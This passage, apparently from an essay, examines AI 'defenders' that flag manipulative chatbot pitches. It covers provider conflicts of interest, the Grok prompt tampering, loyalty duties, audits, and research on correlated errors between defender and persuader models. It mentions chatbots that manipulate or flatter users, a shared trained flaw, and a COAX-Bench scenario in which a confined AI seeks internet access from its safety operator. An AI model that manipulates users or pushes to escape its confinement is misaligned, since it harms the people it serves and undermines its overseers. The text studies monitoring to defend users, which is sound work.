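Selling protection by subscription removes the advertisers but gives the provider a reason to exaggerate the danger. In 2019 the retailer Office Depot and its software supplier, Support.com, agreed to pay $35 million to settle a case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission. The commission alleged that a free "PC Health Check" reported signs of malware whenever a customer ticked any of four boxes about common computer problems, and that shops then used the result to sell repairs. A defender could similarly mislead users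 with a monthly report of "47 manipulation attempts blocked", most of them false alarms.

A provider that profits from the time people spend in its app loses money whenever its defender persuades someone to close a manipulative chat. In Boursorama's *IA générative : des experts appellent Macron à mieux protéger les utilisateurs* (2026), Raphaël Gaillard, a psychiatrist who co-chaired a French commission on generative AI, describes chatbots as always available and intent only on keeping people online. That is too sweeping to apply to every product, but it fairly describes what some business models reward.

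Owners and employees can also have political aims. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot on X, started to answer unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim popular on the far right. Its developer, xAI, said in a statement on X that someone had bypassed the company's review process on 14 May and made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The statement did not name the person or give a motive. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and monitor its answers around the clock.

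People noticed the change within hours because the answers were so out of place. If the same person had told Grok to be slightly more lenient toward one party when users asked it to check a post, the change could have gone unnoticed for months. Publishing the prompt would help people detect only changes to the prompt itself. When Grok posted antisemitic messages that July, xAI apologized and attributed them to an update, active for 16 hours, in code "upstream" of the bot.

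Governments can openly impose a slant on defenders. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values", and a defender that complied might have to treat accurate criticism of the government as manipulation. Elected governments also have a stake in how defenders judge persuasion, since they run their own persuasive campaigns.

### A duty of loyalty, and how anyone would prove a breach

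Doctors and lawyers know more than the people they serve and learn their secrets, so the law requires them to put those people's interests first. Jack Balkin argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that some online companies are in a similar position and should owe their users comparable duties. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the idea in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). The duty they proposed would forbid companies from designing products or using personal data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them.

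With a defender, the advantage is that a user could win a case against the provider without having to find a false statement. If the provider set a more lenient threshold for its advertisers, it would have favoured itself even if every note the user saw was accurate.

Lina Khan and David Pozen argue against treating social networks as fiduciaries in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors of these companies already owe duties to shareholders, they write, and a business built on targeted advertising can't be loyal to both shareholders and users. This objection is strong against social networks and against advertising businesses that offer a defender as a free feature. It is weaker against a company that sells only a defender, because its shareholders know that the product is loyalty to users. A duty of loyalty also works better for purchases than for politics, where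 people disagree about what the user's best interests are.

Nobody can enforce the duty without evidence of what the defender does, which independent audits could supply. The French commission, set up by France's AI and Digital Council at the government's request, proposed checks on chatbots among the 18 recommendations it presented to President Macron on 10 November 2026. According to KultureGeek's *Une commission veut encadrer les chatbots IA en France*, companies would have to show before release that their chatbots do not exploit users' vulnerabilities, and would face regular checks afterwards, especially when a model changed significantly. The commission also wants to ban hidden advertising in answers, label commercially influenced content, and let people see, contest and refuse the commercial use of what a chatbot has inferred about them.

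The most useful proposal for policing a defender, though a less prominent one, would give authorities and approved researchers access to data on how models are trained, used and make money. An auditor could then compare how often a defender flags similar messages from companies that do and don't pay its provider. Tang and colleagues explain why audits need such records. Their participants couldn't tell whether a product appeared in an answer because someone had paid for it or because the model had often seen it in training. An auditor with only the answers would have the same difficulty.

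Audits have other weak points. A defender that adapts to each user may treat a tester's account differently from a real one. Annual inspections would have missed a change that lasted 16 hours, so auditors would need a log of every update and the power to rerun their tests at any time. An auditor whom the provider chooses and pays also has a conflict of interest. The French proposals concern consumer chatbots, so a classifier that only flags messages might fall outside them. The proposals also have no legal force, as Lui's *Édito IA : la flatterie des chatbots, un modèle d’affaires* (2026) notes, and some depend on agreement at the European level.

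### Open models and other sources of money

If the defender's weights are open, a user can keep a copy that nobody can alter remotely, and testers can examine the same version that people are running. After an update, testers can also give the old and new versions the same messages and publish the differences. This would reveal whether the defender had become more lenient toward advertisers, even if nobody announced the change.

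But a slant can be as hard to find in a model with open weights as in a secret one, so somebody still has to test for it. A copy that isn't updated also goes out of date as scams change. Most people would get their updates from whoever maintained the most convenient app, and that maintainer would become the new gatekeeper.

Changing who pays for the defender would address the source of the conflict of interest. Forethought sees subscription software as one way to compete with platforms that depend on advertising. But paid software can still carry advertisements. ChatGPT's paid Go plan has them, although its Plus and Pro plans do not. People on the free plan can opt out of advertisements in exchange for fewer daily messages. A similar rule for defenders would give the weakest protection to people with the least money, who can least afford a bad purchase.

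Public funding could give everyone a defender, but it risks political interference. An independent board and a budget fixed for several years would reduce that risk but not remove it. A government could also limit the defender to fraud and consumer purchases, so that it would not judge election leaflets, where the state's own interests are strongest.

### Rivals that can read the conversation

Competition pushes a provider to offer a good defender if users can recognise a bad one and leave. Users rarely see what a defender missed, so a bad one is hard to recognise. Published test results would help, as crash tests help people who can't judge a car's safety from a test drive. Leaving is difficult if the defender comes with the phone and has learned the user's circumstances over several years, though it would be easier if the user controlled the stored data.

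A rival must also be able to read the messages. Forethought expects that platforms might resist add-ons that filter their content, because such tools could cut advertising revenue. Facebook set a precedent in 2021 when it disabled the accounts of the New York University researchers behind Ad Observer, a browser extension that volunteers used to collect the political advertisements they saw. Facebook said it was protecting people's privacy because the extension gathered their data without permission. The researchers replied that they collected the advertisements, not private information about users.

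An access right would take this decision away from the platform. If the user asked, the platform would have to pass the conversation to an approved defender as it happened, and it could not penalise the user for asking. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already requires the largest platforms, if the European Commission has designated them, to give users and the third parties they authorise continuous, real-time access to the users' data. Extending this requirement to every conversation with a sales agent would be a modest step in principle.

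A fraudster could exploit the right of access by offering a "defender" of their own. Someone would have to vet applicants, and the right would be worth little if the platform did it. The user's friends might also not want another company to read their messages. A sensible first version would cover only conversations with businesses and their chatbots, since a business has little privacy interest in a sales pitch. Even then, an outside defender would not have the agent's instructions unless the law also required the platform to disclose them.

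Access and published tests look like the most promising combination, because neither relies on the provider's good intentions. The duty of loyalty would add a penalty for any favouritism shown by the tests.

### When a flawed defender beats none

One could reasonably reply that people face manipulation now and shouldn't have to wait for a perfectly independent defender. To see when this reply holds, suppose a user meets 100 manipulative sales pitches over several years, 80 from strangers and 20 from companies that advertise with the defender's provider. Without a defender, 30% of the pitches succeed, so the user makes 30 bad purchases.

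Now suppose the user installs a defender that halves the strangers' success rate and ignores the advertisers. The strangers make 12 sales. The user trusts unflagged messages more than before, so the advertisers' success rate rises from 30% to 40% and they make eight sales. The user makes 20 bad purchases instead of 30. At these rates, and if every bad purchase costs the same, the defender would do more harm than good only if advertisers sent more than 60% of the manipulative pitches.

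In a vote, though, a slanted defender may leave each user better off but make the town's result less fair, because it removes errors that would have cancelled out errors in the opposite direction. Suppose that, without a defender, manipulation wins each side in the high street vote 300 extra votes. Manipulation has then misled 600 people but has not changed the margin. If a slanted defender cuts the Yes campaign's gain to 100 and leaves the No campaign's at 300, it protects 200 people but shifts the margin by 200 votes toward No.

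The reply also depends on the assumption that users would have no protection without this defender. For political conversations, they could already use Orchinik and Rand's short warning, which cut persuasion by nearly half and which no provider can quietly change after the user has read it. A free defender that comes with every phone could also leave independent developers with too few customers to survive.

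The case for accepting a flawed defender is therefore strongest when its provider gains nothing from the manipulation and the user could lose a lot. Google has little reason to help a caller who impersonates a bank, so a user can sensibly leave Android's scam detection on. But the user has good reason to get a second opinion before relying on a Google assistant to assess a pitch from a company that advertises with Google.

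## When defender and persuader are built on the same models

A defender can also fail because it has too much in common with the persuader. A few companies' language models run a great many chatbots, so even a provider with no stake in a sale could build its defender on the same model as the broker's chatbot. The two systems would then share a lineage, which could mean a base model, training data, training methods or a developer. This could weaken the user's protection in three ways:

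- Both systems may have learned the same false belief. Suppose the broker's fund introduced a penalty for early withdrawal last month, and both models learned from older web pages that it has none. The chatbot tells the user she can take her money out at any time, and the defender doesn't object.
- The defender may find text like its own more convincing. It might flag a pitch in another model's style but let through the same pitch in the style it would have used itself.
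- One training flaw may give both systems the same aim. If the developer rewarded the base model for pleasing users, the chatbot may praise the user's plan to put everything into one fund, and the defender may praise it too.

Shared false beliefs and familiar style need separate tests. To look for shared false beliefs, testers can ask the defender and the persuader the same factual questions and count identical wrong answers. To find out whether a familiar style matters, they can have several models reword the same pitch without changing its content, then check whether the defender flags its own model's version less often.

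Neither test would reveal a shared aim. A defender could get all the facts right and recognise every tactic, yet fail to warn the user about the one kind of influence its training favours. To study that, testers need a known flaw. They could train a base model to favour one brand, build the defender and the persuader from it, and compare that defender with one built from an unaltered model.

### What a second checker adds

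Suppose two checkers read the same manipulative messages. One misses a share *a* of them and the other misses a share *b*. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss a share *ab*. If they tend to miss the same messages, more get past both:

joint miss rate = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Here r is the correlation between their misses. If each checker misses 20% of cases and r is 0, 4% of cases get past both. If r is 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.16, or 8 percentage points, so 12% get past both. The second checker is still useful, but it catches only half as many of the first one's misses as an independent checker would.

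The formula also applies to a persuader and a defender, if *a* is the share of questions on which the persuader is honestly mistaken and *b* is the share on which the defender is. The two can be wrong in different ways, though, and the worst case is when they give the same wrong answer. If the chatbot wrongly puts the withdrawal penalty at zero and the defender wrongly puts it at 3%, the user still gets a warning.

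The formula assumes that nobody is exploiting the overlap, as a persuader would by testing its drafts on a copy of the defender's model.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions, one covering 71 models and the other 349. When two models in the smaller collection were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the larger collection, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

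Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points in the smaller collection and 7 in the larger. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often. In the smaller collection, the regression implies that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average shared wrong answers about 13 points more often than an average pair. In the larger collection, accuracy and a shared company had effects of similar size.

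Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Their measure resembles Cohen's kappa, but it calculates chance agreement from the two models' accuracy and uses the probability each model gives to every option. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this.

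The newest measurements cover much stronger models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models judge which answer was better in 400 pairs from a general test and 300 from a safety test.

| Judges | General test: accuracy | General test: error correlation | Safety test: accuracy | Safety test: error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 65% | 0.29 |
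| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 65% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 71% | 0.60 |

The three models in the last row come from different companies, yet on the general test they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If each model errs 8% of the time and the correlation between their errors is 0.56, the formula gives a joint error rate of nearly 5%, so a second judge would miss more than half of the first judge's errors. On the safety test, the three were only slightly more accurate than the small models but shared far more errors, which suggests that accuracy does not fully explain the overlap.

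*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a contrary result. Across 62 tasks, the errors of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.12), while those of eight weaker models correlated at 0.90. But the comparison includes only one pair of strong models. Mistakes in answer keys are a more general reason for doubt. When a key is wrong, two models that give the right answer are counted as sharing an error, and such cases make up a larger share of the recorded errors as models improve.

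On balance, models seem to become more similar as they become more capable, at least on tests with fixed answers. The similarity extends to forecasts, which a defender can't check by looking up the answer. On 568 forecasting questions in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. A user who doubts a broker's claim that a sector will recover may gain little by asking a second chatbot.

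### Whether models favour text like their own

Goel and colleagues also asked nine models to mark written answers from 39 others as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

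Shared false beliefs could produce this apparent favouritism. A judge without an answer key will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given that answer itself, regardless of the answer's style. Kim and colleagues explain a similar pattern in their data this way.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) leaves the same ambiguity. In the study, 37 models solved nine kinds of problem and checked one another's solutions. Checkers accepted more wrong solutions when these came from models whose solutions resembled their own. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves and others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Checking helped most when the checker came from another family, and it helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual recall. To check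 a factual claim from memory, a model needs the same knowledge it would have needed to answer. This is a problem for a defender because sales pitches contain many factual claims.

*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, uses a stricter design. Its researchers hid which model had written each wrong answer and tested whether a checker accepted its own errors more often than other models' errors. They accounted for some checkers being lenient with every model and some models' errors being more convincing to every checker. A tester could use the same design with a defender and several persuaders, then add reworded pitches to separate the effect of style from that of belief.

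Research on self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output too highly, gives mixed results. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies confused bias with quality, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 had a self-preference ratio of 1.66 on an instruction-following test, where 1 means no preference. Most of the other 11 judges had ratios between 1.0 and 1.2. GPT-5's ratio for models in its own family was 1.27, but the margin of error includes 1.

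Other studies found no clear preference. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests models on child safety, reports no strong sign that judges were lenient toward models from their own families. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) had four chatbots score cybersecurity plans labeled with the wrong models' names. Seeing its own name on a plan changed a chatbot's score by an average of zero across 108 comparisons. That rules out a large preference based on names, but a model could still respond to a familiar style.

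All these models were grading answers or plans, whereas a defender has instructions to look for manipulation. Those instructions may make it less receptive to a familiar style.

### Wardens from the persuader's own family

Wachowiak and colleagues tested defenders against related persuaders in COAX-Bench, a set of 14 simulated scenarios. In one, a sales representative pushes a charity to buy a $1,200 plan when the $700 plan is enough. In another, an AI system confined to a test environment asks its safety operator for internet access. Language models played every part, including the user, in 16,212 interactions.

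In each of 9,408 of these conversations, the researchers used models from a single family, one of seven. The family's strongest model was the persuader and its weakest was the user. The warden was the weakest, middle or strongest model. When it was the strongest, the warden and the persuader were the same model.

| Warden | Persuader's success |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Weak (same model as the user) | 13.5% |
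| Middle | 12.8% |
| Strong (same model as the persuader) | 10.8% |

Wardens still gave protection when they came from the same model family as the persuader, and the one identical to the persuader did best. Its lead was statistically significant over the weak warden but not over the middle one. The drawback was the 14.8-point fall in honest advisers' success mentioned earlier. The human trial also paired two Gemini models, and the warden protected people there too.

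These results don't show that shared lineage is harmless. The strong warden was both the most capable and the most similar to the persuader, so its capability may have outweighed any harm from that similarity. An equally capable warden from another developer might have done even better.

The researchers also ran a better comparison, testing wardens from several families against the same persuaders. In the other 6,804 interactions, the persuaders were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, and the wardens included the weakest model from each of the seven families. Three of the 21 persuader–warden pairs therefore shared a family. But the published results average each warden's performance over all three persuaders, so they don't show whether Claude Haiku, for example, was worse at stopping Claude Opus than at stopping the other two. Results for each pair would show this if the analysis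 accounted for some persuaders being harder for every warden to stop.

The simulations were also a weak test of shared false beliefs, because most of the relevant facts were in the scenario. A warden didn't need to know anything about the software market to see that the charity was buying more than it needed.

In the warden experiments, the researchers gave the persuader a hidden goal and told the warden to watch for manipulation, so the two systems had opposing instructions however similar their training was. Rahman and colleagues also gave opposing instructions to two advisers, both running on GPT-4o, and the one told to argue for the right answer still helped people resist the other. These results don't show whether a defender would help if the persuader's tendency to manipulate came from training they share rather than from instructions. The defender's instructions might still help, since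 a model that flatters people in conversation may be able to criticise flattery when asked. Only a test with a known shared flaw would show how much they help.

### Choosing a defender that errs differently

Lu and colleagues' results support using a defender from a different developer as a remedy, but this is little guarantee that the two models will make different errors. In Hossain and colleagues' general test, the average error correlation was 0.42 among leading models from different companies and 0.40 among the three Gemini models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a modest advantage for mixing model families. Errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on a mixed set of questions, and at 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set.

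Companies train their models on much of the same public text, and some build on another company's model, which users can't always detect. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models.

Measuring how often two models make the same errors is more reliable than judging by who developed them. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a second checker from another family shared no fewer errors with the first than one from the same family did. The largest gain, 10 points, came from two Qwen models of different sizes, whose errors overlapped least. The study compared only six arrangements, but its method is easy to copy. If two checkers each miss 20% of manipulative messages, then out of 100 such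 messages, both should miss about four if their errors are independent and about 12 if the correlation is 0.5. That difference is usually large enough to detect.

A weaker model can be a useful second checker if it makes different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight ones. Given the accuracies in the table, a leading model and a small one would both be wrong on about 3.6% of pairs, compared with nearly 5% for two leading models. But the small model would disagree with the leading one about a third of the time, and would usually be wrong when it did. A defender that showed its user every disagreement would therefore raise many false alarms. It would do better to look something up when the models disagree.

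Adding more models and taking a vote is less promising. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the vote sometimes rejected a correct answer. Hossain and colleagues' mixed panel of leading and small models did better than the three leading models on the safety test (71.3% against 68.0%) but worse on the general one (91.5% against 93.3%).

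Correlations between pairs of models can also make a panel look safer than it is. Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17 (5.2%). The correlations between pairs predicted about 2%. The 5.2% is imprecise because it rests on so few problems, but all the models do seem to fail on some of the same questions.

### Checks that don't rely on a similar model

Two checkers are less likely to fail together if they use different methods. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software testing, cites research in which combining models delivered less than half the gain in reliability expected if the models failed independently. It also cites theoretical work suggesting that well-chosen differences in method can do better. For a defender, one checker might look for pressure in the conversation while another ignores the conversation and compares the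 fund with its rivals. The methods have to differ in substance, because a classifier trained on a language model's labels may inherit that model's mistakes, and two systems that search the web may both rely on the same outdated page.

A model's errors don't affect ordinary software or official records. In the opening example, the fund's current terms would show the withdrawal penalty, and a calculator would get the charges right. But these checks answer only narrow questions, and they help only if they are run. A defender that has wrongly learned that the fund has no penalty has no reason to look for one. The app should therefore look up charges and withdrawal terms before every fund purchase, rather than let the model decide whether to check. Likewise, a rule that holds large payments overnight works even if the pitch has persuaded the defender.

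Reports from people can reveal failures that every model shares. If many customers complain about a broker that no defender flagged, the defenders probably share a blind spot. But complaints arrive after the harm, and people who don't realise they were steered won't complain.

Providers could instead pay trained reviewers to read a random sample of unflagged conversations, with the users' consent. At the rates in the earlier 1,000-message example, only about two in every 1,000 unflagged messages would be manipulative, so reviewers would find more manipulation by concentrating on conversations with sellers. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify the mistakes that AI judges on a panel share.

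Human reviewers are especially important for finding a flaw that both models picked up in training, but they can have the same weakness that caused it. If a model learned to flatter because people gave flattering answers high ratings, reviewers who rate the defender's replies may reward the flattery again. Reviewers should instead check specific points, such as whether the defender mentioned the risk of putting all one's savings into a single fund.
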